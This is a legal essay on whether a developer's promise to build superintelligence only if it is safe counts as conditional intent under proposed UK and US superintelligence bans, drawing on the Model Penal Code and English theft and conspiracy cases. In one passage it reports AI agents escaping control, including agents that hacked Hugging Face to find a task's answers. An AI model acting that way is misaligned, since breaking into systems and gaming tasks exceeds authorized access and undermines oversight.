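Still, the probability that a condition will be met is a poor guide to whether it removes the harm. A thief with a rich and doting aunt may be almost certain to return the coat he took, while a guest who plans to check the label may have an even chance of keeping the one he took. Yet only the thief is willing to keep another person's property. Likewise, a developer's expectation that it will never solve alignment shows only that its condition may never be met, not that the condition would protect anyone.

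Some scholars would go further than Katyal. In a note, Child counts Alexander and Kessler among those who argue, in effect, for abolishing ulterior intent as an element of crimes. Legislators who took that advice would have to ban superintelligence by specifying which training runs or risks are forbidden, and the developer's "only if it proves safe" condition would matter much less.

### How broadly to describe the harm

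The four-step test works smoothly only if everyone agrees on what the harm is. The commentary to Hawaii's *Conditional intent* gives the example of a burglar who intends to steal only if nobody else is in the building. It treats him as obviously guilty, and he is if the harm is theft or invasion of property. But a common reason for punishing burglary more severely than theft is that burglars may hurt people they find inside. If we described the harm as violence against occupants, his condition would appear to remove it, because there would be nobody to hurt. Almost no one would accept that result, but the rule's wording doesn't determine which description to use.

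Judge Orlofsky avoided the problem in *United States v. Anderson*, a carjacking appeal he decided before *Holloway*. In a passage that Waxman and colleagues quote, he listed three harms Congress might have had in mind: the theft of cars, threats of death or serious injury made to get them, and death or serious injury itself. He concluded that a driver's decision to give up the car did not remove any of these harms, so he did not need to decide which one Congress meant.

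In the developer's case, a court would have to decide which harm the law aims at. If the harm is a superintelligence that kills people or escapes human control, the condition that the system be safe addresses it. If the harm is the existence of any superintelligence, the condition does nothing to prevent it. If legislators also feared the models that companies would build along the way, a condition on the final step would come too late to prevent harm from those models.

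Each side would have an incentive to distort its description of the harm the law aims at. A defendant will name the ultimate injury and leave out everything that leads to it. For example, a man who possesses heroin might intend to sell it only to customers who have a nurse beside them. If death by overdose were the only harm drug laws aimed at, he might escape a charge of possession with intent to distribute. But a court would surely say that legislators who banned heroin sales did not mean to let each dealer design his own precautions.

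A prosecutor who defines the harm as whatever the statute forbids defines it too broadly. Under that definition the dealer would be guilty, but so would the nurse with the scalpel. A condition could excuse only if it removed an element of the offence, and the reference to "harm or evil" would add nothing. A sensible description lies between these extremes. Judges can look for it in the statute's words, its history and the kinds of conduct its drafters discussed, much as Stevens did when he interpreted the carjacking law.

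A developer cannot settle the matter by choosing the description it finds most reasonable. The *Model Penal Code* generally gives no defence to a person who misunderstands what a law means. It makes an exception for someone who reasonably relies on an official statement that later proves wrong, such as a court's decision or an interpretation from the agency that enforces the law. Defendants must prove that this defence more likely than not applies. A company that assumed a ban was aimed only at *dangerous* superintelligence would therefore take a considerable risk unless the regulator had officially said so.

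### Must the condition work, or is it enough to mean it?

Suppose the guest with the coat misreads the name on the label in poor light and keeps someone else's coat, believing it is his own. His condition ruled out the harm if we judge the plan as he understood it, because he meant to keep only his own coat, but it may have ruled out much less if we judge how the plan was likely to turn out when he carried it out. Section 2.02(6) does not specify which of these a court should do.

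There is a good case for asking only what the guest sincerely meant. The rule concerns purpose, and the Code defines purpose by what a person is consciously trying to do. The Code also makes a mistake of fact a defence if the mistake negates the purpose the offence requires, which is why the guest is careless but not a thief. Courts also judge people by their beliefs when those beliefs are incriminating. In *Seeney v. United States*, which the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission cites, the court held that a person can intend to commit attempted drug possession if he *believes* he is dealing with a controlled substance. It seems only fair that a false belief should sometimes remove a guilty intention if it can also supply one.

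But the drafters required that the condition negative the harm in fact, not just in the defendant's mind. This makes sense if legislators care mainly about what happens to victims. A man might intend to have sex with a woman only if she consents, but think that silence is consent. He may be sincere, but his condition would allow much of the harm that the law of rape is meant to prevent. Excusing sincere defendants would also reward overconfidence, because a company that never doubted its safety tests would have a better defence than one that studied them carefully and admitted that they might be wrong.

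The two readings usually give the same answer in the standard examples because the condition is easy to check, since a woman can say no and a coat has a label. They could give very different answers for a developer, which may have no comparably clear way of telling whether a superintelligence is safe. An honest developer satisfies the exception however poor its tests are if sincerity is enough, but the quality of the tests may decide the case if the condition has to actually prevent the harm.

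Neither reading is satisfactory when taken to its limit. If a condition had to exclude the harm with certainty, it would excuse nobody, since people sometimes misunderstand each other about consent or misread labels. The rule also does not allow for degrees. A condition either negatives the harm or does not, even when a developer's tests would catch ninety-nine dangerous systems out of a hundred and the one they miss could cause a catastrophe.

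Uncertainty about the tests might even help the developer. Waxman and colleagues stress that the government must always prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. If a court treated the reliability of the condition as part of that proof, prosecutors could lose because experts disagreed about whether the tests worked. Legislators could avoid this by making recklessness enough for guilt. A developer that knew its tests were unreliable and went ahead anyway could then be guilty even if it sincerely intended to build only a safe system.

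Where a statute requires purpose, the best reading may be that a condition excuses the defendant only if it is sincere and the defendant has a reasonably dependable way of telling whether it is met. This would excuse the guest, who can normally read a coat's label, but not the man who takes silence for consent. Section 2.02(6) does not spell out this requirement, and a judge who adopted it would still have to decide how dependable the method must be. A court could tolerate an occasional mistake about a coat but reasonably demand a far more dependable method for a system that might kill everyone.

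## What harm the proposed bans aim to prevent

Judging by their wording, both of the bans that lawmakers proposed in September 2026 would forbid superintelligence whether or not it is safe. This weakens the defense of a developer who would build it only if it proved safe, because that condition is an excuse only if it rules out the harm the law is meant to prevent. But the bans' supporters talk mostly about machines that nobody can control, so a developer that refuses to build such machines can say that it shares their goal.

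### What counts as superintelligence in the British bill

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons noted that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI published the bill the day before Sobel was due to present it. Figueiredo found that the government is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security instead of backing the bill. ControlAI's full draft dates from May, so its wording may differ in places from the bill Sobel introduced.

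The first purpose in section 1 of the draft is "the effective prevention of the development of artificial superintelligence systems" in Britain. The others are to monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence and to make progress towards an international ban. Section 1 does not distinguish between safe and unsafe superintelligence.

Under section 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, get around or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention how intelligent the system must be, so a system that could defeat the army would qualify even if it were poor at other tasks, and outperforming people at nearly everything would not be enough without such a threat.

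A developer's lawyer might rely on the word "can" in section 3, arguing that if researchers had shown a system would never harm anyone, it cannot cause serious damage and so is not a superintelligence. The safety condition would then work like the condition of the man who will kill only if his victim is not a police officer, because the developer would intend to build only what the offence leaves out.

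"Can" more naturally refers to what a system is able to do than to what it is likely to do. The British army can overthrow the government, although hardly anyone expects it to. An aligned superintelligence would also be able to overthrow the government, even if hardly anyone expected it to. Alignment also doesn't determine whom the system obeys. A system that faithfully did whatever its developer wanted could disable the police if the developer wanted that.

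The lawyer would have a stronger case if her client used "safe" to mean that the system is *unable* to overpower the state, whoever gives it orders. That condition takes the system outside section 3, but it also means that the client has given up on building superintelligence as the bill defines it. A separate amendment from Sobel takes a similar approach. Its definition, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers AI systems that can, among other things, "escape human oversight". A developer would have a good argument under that wording if it could prove that its system was unable to escape, but proving only that the system would not try to escape would not help much.

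### Which precautions count

Section 7 of the draft creates two offences of developing superintelligence. One covers people who intentionally engage in activities designed to develop it or to make its development easier, and the other covers people who recklessly disregard the risk of doing so. Section 7(3) rules out several defences to the intentional offence. A company cannot defend itself by showing that it meant to produce "benefits of any kind", that the work was a sideline to other research, or that it followed a code of practice or "self-regulatory commitments" that purport to limit the risks.

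The last of these comes close to describing a developer's safety condition. A company that publishes a policy of building superintelligence only if it is safe has made a self-regulatory commitment about risk, and section 7(3) would stop it from using that policy as a defence.

Strictly, though, a conditional purpose is not a defence. Someone who admits to a killing but says it was self-defence is offering a defence, while someone who claims to have been in another town is denying something the prosecution has to prove. The developer could argue that it is also making a denial, citing its policy as evidence that its activities were never "designed to develop" a superintelligence. I would be surprised if this worked, since it would let companies bring back almost every commitment that section 7(3) excludes, but the subsection doesn't quite forbid it.

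The rules on recklessness also show what the drafters feared. Under section 8, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that their activities could develop or help develop a superintelligence, and they either failed to give the risk due consideration or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. A company that never thought about the risk could therefore be guilty, though it would not be reckless under the *Model Penal Code*, where recklessness requires consciously disregarding the risk.

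Judges must also consider any precautions a person took beyond those the law required, but section 8(4) excludes precautions "designed to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent, the development" of a superintelligence. Stopping a training run because the model is getting too good at breaking into computers counts as a precaution, but spending a billion pounds on making a future superintelligence kind to people doesn't, because it does nothing to prevent the superintelligence from being developed. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the view that the bill is aimed only at unsafe superintelligence.

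A safety condition could matter more at sentencing. An individual who commits either offence could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved, and would normally have to order their destruction. Section 17(4) requires the judge, when choosing a sentence, to consider steps the offender took to "prevent, limit or mitigate the risk of developing, deploying or operating" a superintelligence. Read strictly, this again concerns only the risk that somebody builds or runs one, not what it might do afterwards. But section 17 has no exception like the one in section 8(4), and a developer could argue that the drafters left it out on purpose. A judge might well be more lenient with a company that was determined not to build anything dangerous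 than with one that didn't care.

Section 22 gives individuals a defence of having had no intention to take part in an offence, which sounds more helpful to a cautious developer than it is. The defendant has to show three things:

- that they had no intention of taking part in activities that "would or might" contribute to an offence
- that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so
- that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it

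An engineer who thought she was working on a spam filter might manage this. Her chief executive, who has told newspapers that he hopes to build superintelligence once it is safe, fails on the second point. He probably also fails on the first, because a plan to build superintelligence under some condition *might* lead to an offence.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar released the text of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, three weeks after announcing it. The bill had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most domains, or if it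 could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

The first definition does not mention danger, so a superintelligence that outperformed people at most things and never hurt anyone would still be illegal. The second does mention danger, but like the British definition it concerns what the system is *able* to do. A developer's system would have to fall outside both definitions to be legal, and building it only if it proved safe would not take it outside the first.

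In their earlier summary, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could arguably have used that wording against models already on sale. If Stan describes the published text accurately, the definition no longer covers systems that only match human abilities.

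An individual who violates the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves the company. The penalties also cover attempts to violate or circumvent the ban. The summary includes no mental element, such as intent or knowledge, for the completed offence. When Congress leaves one out of a serious criminal statute, American judges usually read one in, but they may require only that the defendant knew what it was building. Conditional purpose would therefore matter mainly in prosecutions for attempt, before anyone had built a superintelligence.

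Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, according to Stan, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

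Sanders and Casar propose a ban on advanced AI that lets companies go ahead once officials have set rules and approved their plans. Their proposed ban on superintelligence has no such exception. They evidently knew how to write a safety condition into a statute, but they left it out of the ban that matters most to a developer who would build superintelligence only if it proved safe.

The developer would reply that the sponsors want to prevent loss of control, and that a company that will never build an uncontrollable system has promised not to cause that harm. It would quote a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Sanders promised to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control" and Casar wanted to ban those "too powerful to control". They cited recent cases in which AI systems had escaped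 human control and broken into other companies' computers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described one case, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a task they had been set.

The same press release shows that the sponsors knew about such promises. They cited statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would stop development if they could not make a system safe, and Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause. They complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up its promise, and described the bill as a way of holding them "to their words". The bill's permanent ban goes well beyond any of the promises, though a developer could argue that holding a company to a conditional promise means enforcing the condition. Legislators who have read a company's safety condition and think it worthless are unlikely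 to have meant it as an exception.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some supporters of a ban want conditions under which it could end. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

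A law based on the Statement would put the idea behind the developer's safety condition into the ban itself, with two changes. Scientists in general, not just the company, would have to agree that superintelligence was safe. The public could also refuse it, even if every scientist considered it safe.

Neither of the September bills includes these conditions. The British draft has no procedure for approving a superintelligence, and the American ban is permanent, although a future legislature could repeal either one. Supporters of the bills do not all want the same thing. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes two employees of AI companies who support the American bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", which suggests that he might reconsider. Juan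 Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and says "we shouldn't be playing such games." He seems to object to the gamble itself, even though it might turn out well.

### Three harms and three conditions

A ban on superintelligence could be aimed at any of three harms, or at several of them together.

The most obvious harm is that somebody builds a superintelligence that people cannot control. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects both September bills to growing fears of this, and Sobel gives it as his reason for treating superintelligence as a threat to national security. If this is the only harm the bans aim to prevent, a controllable superintelligence would not cause the harm they are meant to prevent.

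Legislators could also regard the existence of any superintelligence as the harm, since even an obedient one could put most people out of work or give its owner more power than anyone ought to have. Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban* lists severe social and economic disruption, as well as loss of control, among the concerns behind proposals for a ban. Legislators might also forbid all superintelligence because they don't trust anyone to tell which systems are safe. Similarly, a town council worried about escaped tigers might ban all pet tigers, with no exception for residents who consider their fences strong enough.

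Finally, the harm could be that a private company makes the decision for everybody else. A man who replaces the wall between his garden and his neighbour's without asking wrongs the neighbour, even if the new wall is better. In the press release, Sanders objected to leaving the future of humanity to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and insisted that the people of the world must determine it. A company that built even a perfectly safe superintelligence without asking anyone would be doing what he objected to.

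The table applies the four-step test to three conditions that a developer might set, supposing each time that the condition is met.

| The developer will build superintelligence only... | An uncontrollable superintelligence | Any superintelligence at all | A private decision without public consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if we judge it safe" | Could still occur if the developer judges badly | Would occur | Would occur |
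| "if an independent body certifies it" | Could still occur if the body judges badly, though this may be less likely | Would occur | Would occur unless the public has given the body authority to decide |
| "if the ban is lifted" | Could still occur, but building would be lawful | Would occur, but building would be lawful | Would not occur if legislators lifted the ban with public support |

The condition developers mention most often is that they themselves judge the system safe. This condition does worst because it helps with only one of the harms, and even then their judgement must be good, unless a court would accept a sincere belief that the system is safe.

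Certification by an independent body improves on this, but how much depends on where the body gets its authority. Auditors hired by the developer provide a second opinion about safety, but the decision to build superintelligence is still private. If legislators create the body and give it the power to approve or refuse, its approval is also a form of public consent. Even a public body's certificate would not help, though, under a law aimed at all superintelligence, including the safe kind.

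The condition "if the ban is lifted" is different, because it can excuse a developer without preventing the harm. Legislators might repeal a ban for a bad reason, such as fear of losing a race, and the superintelligence that followed might kill everyone, even though the developer had waited until building it was legal. Similarly, a man might rent a shop because he plans to sell cannabis there if his state legalises it. It would be strange to accuse him of intending to commit a drug offence, since selling cannabis would be legal by the time he opened. He could still be guilty of possession if he kept a stock of cannabis in the back room while he waited.

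A developer that intends to build superintelligence only if it is legal would need to mean that the ban has been lifted, not just that it has found a way around it. For example, a company might plan to do its early research in Britain and take the last step in a country with no ban. Under section 38 of the British draft, activities carried out wholly abroad are not an offence, but the research in Britain would be an offence under section 7 because it would help to develop a superintelligence. Under the American bill, such a plan might also count as an attempt to circumvent the ban.

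### The best case for each side

A developer's best argument starts from the reasons legislators gave in public. Sobel, Sanders and Casar all warned about losing control of AI. If a judge accepted loss of control as the harm, the developer could argue that the ban is meant for companies willing to risk everyone's lives, and that its own plan excludes that risk. It could add that the penalties make sense only on this reading, because life imprisonment is a normal punishment for endangering a country but a bizarre one for building something harmless that cures diseases. If the ban's wording leaves real doubt about what legislators meant to forbid, an American court should apply the rule of lenity and acquit.

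Supporters of the bans can answer that the developer has confused the reason for a rule with what the rule forbids. Most drivers who exceed the speed limit hurt nobody, but a driver stopped at 100 miles an hour on an empty motorway cannot escape a penalty by proving that he would have slowed down for traffic. Legislators set a fixed limit to avoid arguing with each driver about what is safe. They have more reason to do this with superintelligence, since one mistake could cause a catastrophe, after which it might be impossible to punish the developer. On this reading, the law is meant partly to stop developers from deciding for themselves whether a system is safe.

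Supporters also have better evidence from the text. Under section 7(3) of the British draft, self-regulatory commitments are not a defence, and under section 8(4), making superintelligence less dangerous earns no credit. An English judge would not be bound by the *Model Penal Code*'s exception anyway. The first definition in the American bill would cover a harmless superintelligence, and only the separate pause on advanced AI has a route to approval. Roll Call quoted Casar as saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

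I think the supporters' reading is clearly better for the British draft and probably better for the American bill. The developer's reading would be much stronger under a law that banned only superintelligence that people cannot control. Legislators could write such a law, and Sanders and Casar sometimes talk as though they had written one. Under a law based on the Statement on Superintelligence, the strength of the developer's reading would be somewhere in between. The developer's safety condition would address one of the signatories' concerns, but the developer would still lose unless it was also willing to wait for scientists to agree and the public to consent.

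### When the work is a crime whatever its aim

A British prosecutor might never need to argue about the developer's final aim, because the draft also forbids much of the work that could lead to superintelligence. It does so partly by listing "precursor skills", which are the abilities to break into computer systems, manipulate people into doing serious harm, acquire money or credit, and develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Section 7(2) treats any activity designed to materially improve one of these skills as an activity designed to make superintelligence easier to develop.

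Suppose a security company trains an AI model to break into computers on its own, so that it can find weaknesses in customers' networks before criminals do. The company seems to be guilty under section 7 even though it does not want to create superintelligence, because it set out to improve a precursor skill. A start-up that trains an AI agent to run a profitable online business by itself could be guilty for the same reason. If these companies are guilty, an AI developer that trains its models in the same skills can hardly avoid guilt by saying it will build superintelligence only if it is safe.

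The draft treats automated AI research even more strictly. Section 14 makes it an offence to work intentionally towards AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", with the same penalties as for developing superintelligence. An AI system has material autonomy if it sets or materially influences the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. OpenAI's stated plan to direct its research towards AI that improves itself would probably be illegal under this section if the company carried it out in Britain without that approval, even if it meant to stop before superintelligence.

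A developer that improved a precursor skill by accident could still be prosecuted. The Home Secretary would have to issue regulations requiring developers to take precautions, such as filtering their training data, and breaking these rules without a reasonable excuse would be an offence. A breach connected with the risk of developing superintelligence would also normally be enough to prove recklessness. If a developer's work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk.

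The American bill has two similar features. During the pause, a company could not lawfully develop a system trained with 10^25 operations or more, whether it wanted to build a superintelligence or a better translation service. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these, as it appears in the sponsors' summary, only as a warning sign. If the bill bans every system that can deceive people, it is very broad, since language models can already write convincing lies.

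The argument about conditional purpose would matter most for work that neither bill singles out. A company might buy chips, design data centres or study new training methods with the eventual aim of building superintelligence. None of this is an offence in itself under the British draft, so the prosecution would have to show that the work was designed to develop superintelligence or make its development easier. It would then matter whether the condition "only if it is safe" changes what the work is designed to do.

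### How drafters could settle the question

Legislators who want to ban all superintelligence could add a sentence saying that a person has the forbidden purpose even if they intend to build superintelligence only on some condition, such as its being safe, unless the condition is that the ban has been repealed. The exception would protect companies that obey the law and hope to change it. In the British bill, legislators could also extend section 7(3), which already prevents developers from using self-regulatory commitments as a defence, to make those commitments irrelevant to whether an activity is "designed to develop" superintelligence. The May draft needs another edit anyway, because the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

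If legislators object only to uncontrollable superintelligence, they should make lack of control part of the offence. The prosecution would then have to prove that the defendant intended to build a system that people could not control, or was reckless about whether they could control it. This would suit careful developers but be hard to enforce, because nobody can demonstrate that a system is uncontrollable until someone has built it, and by then a prosecution may be of little use.

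Legislators whose main concern is private companies making the decision themselves could ban building superintelligence without a licence. A company would then intend to commit the offence if it planned to rely on its own judgement, but not if it sincerely planned to build only with a licence. The American bill already takes this approach to advanced AI, and its sponsors could extend it to superintelligence if they were willing to give up the permanent ban.

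They could also copy an earlier bill of Sanders's. In March 2026 he introduced a moratorium on new data centres that, according to the text published by the U.S. Senate (2026), would last until Congress passed a law to safeguard the public from the dangers of AI. That law would have to be one that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. With a clause like this, no developer could claim that a breakthrough in alignment had made the ban obsolete, or that some other AI law had implicitly replaced it. Legislators who agreed with the Statement on Superintelligence could add that they would not vote to end the ban without scientific consensus and public support, although they could not stop a later legislature from ending it without either.

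A ban could also rely less on the developer's purpose. A limit on computing power, like the one in the American pause, is easier to apply than a test of what a company's executives want, but it also covers harmless projects and becomes less useful as researchers learn to build stronger systems with less computing power. Section 29 of the British draft is more flexible. It lets the Home Secretary order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if a model's precursor skills pose a material risk to national security, even if the developer has broken no law. Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. The prosecution only has to prove that the company received the order and carried on, so the company's plans for superintelligence hardly matter.

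Drafters should take care not to ban safety research. The British draft defines a "precursor accelerant" as a scientific goal that would make the development of superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible and that the Home Secretary has listed in regulations. Solving alignment could meet the first condition, because developers who were waiting for a safe way to build superintelligence would then have one. The Home Secretary would presumably not list alignment research, but section 7 also covers activities designed to "facilitate" the development of superintelligence. That could include research intended to help a company meet its safety condition. An express exemption for research that makes AI systems safer without making them more capable would protect most of these researchers, though some research improves both safety and capability.

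## Plans that depend on what an inspection shows

Some developers plan to do safety research first and decide whether to build superintelligence once they have seen the results. English courts have considered similar conditional plans since 1971, when they heard the case of a man who had looked through someone else's handbag in a cinema. American courts have considered them in cases about drug buyers who wanted to inspect the goods first. The need to inspect first has seldom helped defendants who had already decided what they would do if they liked what they found.

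The English cases would matter most under a British ban. A British court would start from English decisions on theft and conspiracy, though it could also read Thomas's and Stevens's opinions in *Holloway*. The conspiracy cases might apply directly, because in England it is generally a crime for two people to agree to commit an offence. If Parliament made it an offence to develop superintelligence, two executives who agreed to develop it could be guilty before anyone had trained anything.

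### A handbag, a van and the wording of the charge

In *R v Easom* (1971), a man picked up a handbag in a cinema, rummaged through it and put it back without taking anything. A jury convicted him of theft, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to Digestible Notes' *Theft and Robbery cases*, the judges reasoned that he had intended to steal only something worth stealing, and that this conditional intent was not enough. He was not guilty of stealing what was in the bag, since he had looked at it and didn't want it, but he had obviously hoped to steal something.

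The Court of Appeal went further in *R v Husseyn* (1977). According to the Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009), a man tampered with the door of a parked van that contained a holdall of equipment, and prosecutors charged him with attempting to steal the equipment. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict if the man had been about to look inside the holdall and meant to steal the contents if they were valuable. The Court of Appeal held that the judge was wrong, because someone who will steal only if he finds something worth stealing does not have "a present intention to steal".

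Campbell points out that the van in *Husseyn* apparently did hold something the man wanted, so his defence did not depend on its holding nothing of the kind. The judges thought he had no intention to steal until he had looked. On that view, hardly any pickpocket intends to steal until he has seen the wallet.

The Court of Appeal narrowed *Husseyn* two years later in two burglary cases, the Attorney-General's References of 1979. The judges followed *R v Walkington* (1979), in which the same court had upheld the burglary conviction of a man who opened a till drawer in a department store and found it empty. They treated *Husseyn* as a problem with the wording of the charge. If the charge names the equipment in the holdall, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to steal it. If he is charged with meaning to steal "some or all of the contents", jurors can convict him even if he had not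 yet decided what to take.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found this solution unsatisfactory because the bag might be empty, or the thief might be looking for something that was never in it. The Commission recommended that Parliament amend the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 so that an intent to commit an offence includes a conditional intent. A man who breaks into a car to see whether there is anything worth stealing would then count as intending to steal, however prosecutors worded the charge.

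A prosecutor could make the same mistake with a developer. Suppose a company plans to examine each of its designs and build whichever one proves safe. If the prosecutor accuses it of intending to build one particular design, the company can reply that it might well have rejected that design. The prosecutor would do better to accuse it of intending to develop *a* superintelligence, which is how the proposed bans describe the offence.

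### Looking for something and deciding about it

Campbell's analysis helps to explain what went wrong in *Husseyn*. He distinguishes a person who intends not to do something from a person who has no intention about it either way. "I don't intend to" can mean both. Before the man at the van looked in the holdall, he intended neither to take the equipment nor to leave it, but he could have had a more general intention that covered it.

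Campbell relies on a standard point of logic, that "all ravens are black" means "if anything is a raven, it is black". Similarly, a thief who intends to steal everything valuable in a van intends, of each thing in it, to steal it if it is valuable. He doesn't have to think of his plan that way. When he opens the holdall, he finds out whether his intention applies to the contents. If they are valuable, he doesn't need to decide again whether to steal them.

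Campbell accepts that what is worth stealing may depend on the thief, since a diver might take a wetsuit that another thief would leave behind. He also notes that something a person never thought of can meet their condition, as when a thief hoping for cash finds a rare stamp. A developer could likewise intend to act on any convincing demonstration of safety without knowing what one would look like.

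Like Ferrero, Campbell thinks conditions need not weaken a person's resolve. He imagines being set on visiting Disneyland if someone offers him a well-paid temporary job in California and several other conditions are met, however unlikely that is. A company can attach many tests to its plan for superintelligence and still be set on building it if the system passes.

### Robbing a bank if the coast is clear

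English law defines a criminal conspiracy as an agreement on a course of conduct that will "necessarily" amount to or involve an offence if the parties carry it out as they intend. In *R v Reed* (1982), two men had agreed that one of them would visit people who were considering suicide and either discourage them or help them to die, depending on what he thought best. The Court of Appeal upheld Reed's conviction for conspiring to aid and abet suicide, although the visitor might have talked all of them out of suicide.

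The judges in *Reed* gave two examples. In one, two people agree to drive from London to Edinburgh within a certain time, which they can do without speeding only if the traffic is exceptionally light. They are not guilty of conspiracy. In the other, two people agree to rob a bank if it seems safe when they get there, and they are guilty.

The word "necessarily" does not help the robbers, even though they may find a police car outside and go home. The test covers only what will happen if they carry out their plan, and if they go home they will not have robbed the bank. The drivers, by contrast, can do everything they set out to do and arrive on time without breaking any law.

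The driving example is less convincing if the pair have agreed to speed whenever traffic holds them up. The Law Commission thinks drug smugglers who agree to use violence if need be can be guilty of conspiracy to assault, even though they might not need to use it. Drivers who have agreed to speed if need be seem no different. The example seems right only for drivers who hope to stay within the limit and have not decided what to do if traffic holds them up.

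A company that wants to build the best coding assistant it can by next year resembles those drivers, because it could succeed completely without creating a superintelligence. It would not resemble them if its executives had agreed to build a superintelligence should a rival force them to. A company that plans to build superintelligence if it is safe resembles the robbers, because it cannot carry out that plan without building one.

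In *R v Saik* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, approved the rule that people who plan to rob a bank tomorrow if the coast is clear are conspiring to rob it. Lord Nicholls said the condition does not make the plan "any less of a conspiracy to rob", and that conditions would make a difference only in "fanciful" cases. Lawyers consulted by the Law Commission generally thought that, to make a difference, a condition might have to be so onerous, extreme or absurd that the person had no true intention at all.

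Saik won his appeal on a different point. He ran a bureau de change and had pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money that he suspected came from crime. According to the LCCSA's *R v Abdul Rahman Saik* (2006), reasonable grounds for suspicion were enough for the completed offence of laundering, but a conspirator had to know, and so intend, that the money would be the proceeds of crime. Later that year, Hughes, Henriques and Field (2006) added in *Suchedina v Regina* that it is not enough for a conspirator to accept the risk that the money is dirty.

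Baroness Hale, dissenting in *Saik*, thought that a man who agrees to change money *even if* it turns out to be criminal conditionally intends to launder criminal money. She suggested that jurors might ask whether he would have said "take it away" or "hand it over" if somebody had told him the truth about the money when it came in.

The majority's view would help executives who agree to train a model they only suspect will be superintelligent, though the British draft's separate offence of recklessness might cover them once they went ahead. Baroness Hale's question is also a good test of a safety condition. Would the executives have gone ahead if somebody had told them, just before the final training run, that the system would be dangerous? If so, "only if it is safe" does not describe their plan.

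But the Law Commission doubted that jurors should have to answer such a question. It worried about hauliers who accept a large sum to bring in sealed containers that may hold either flour or cocaine. Any of them could say afterwards that he would have refused if he had known about the cocaine, and the prosecution would struggle to prove otherwise. An executive can just as easily say that she would have stopped, and that may be just as hard to disprove.

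### Whose safety, and who judges it

A bank robber who wants a robbery to be safe means safe for himself, while a developer who talks about safe superintelligence usually means safe for everyone else. The robber wants no guards or police there, and their absence puts the customers in more danger. The developer's condition is much more respectable, but that may not make much difference in an English court.

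The Law Commission accepts that some conditions defeat an intention. If a man agrees to take part in a robbery only if nobody uses or threatens violence, he has agreed to theft but not robbery, because robbery requires force or the threat of it. But if he agrees to import illegal drugs on the same condition, he is guilty of conspiring to import drugs. Violence is not part of that offence, so his objection to it might at most reduce his sentence.

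Under a ban on all superintelligence, the developer is like the peaceful smuggler. Both have set a condition that protects other people, and will do what the law forbids if it is met. The Law Commission's approach therefore gives the developer less protection than the *Model Penal Code* might, because its test is whether the condition is inconsistent with the offence, with no separate exception for conditions that remove the harm. The developer would have a stronger case under a ban on *unsafe* superintelligence, where it would be like the man who will join in only if there is no violence.

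Safety is also a matter of judgement, and lawyers have disagreed about whether people truly intend an act if the condition for doing it depends on their own later judgement. In *R v O'Hadhmaill* (1996), members of the Irish Republican Army had agreed during a ceasefire to make bombs and to set them off if the ceasefire ended. The Court of Appeal held that this was a conspiracy to cause explosions. The textbook *Smith and Hogan* suggested that the ruling could be criticised, because whether the ceasefire had ended might depend too much on the plotters' own assessment for them to have had a true intention.

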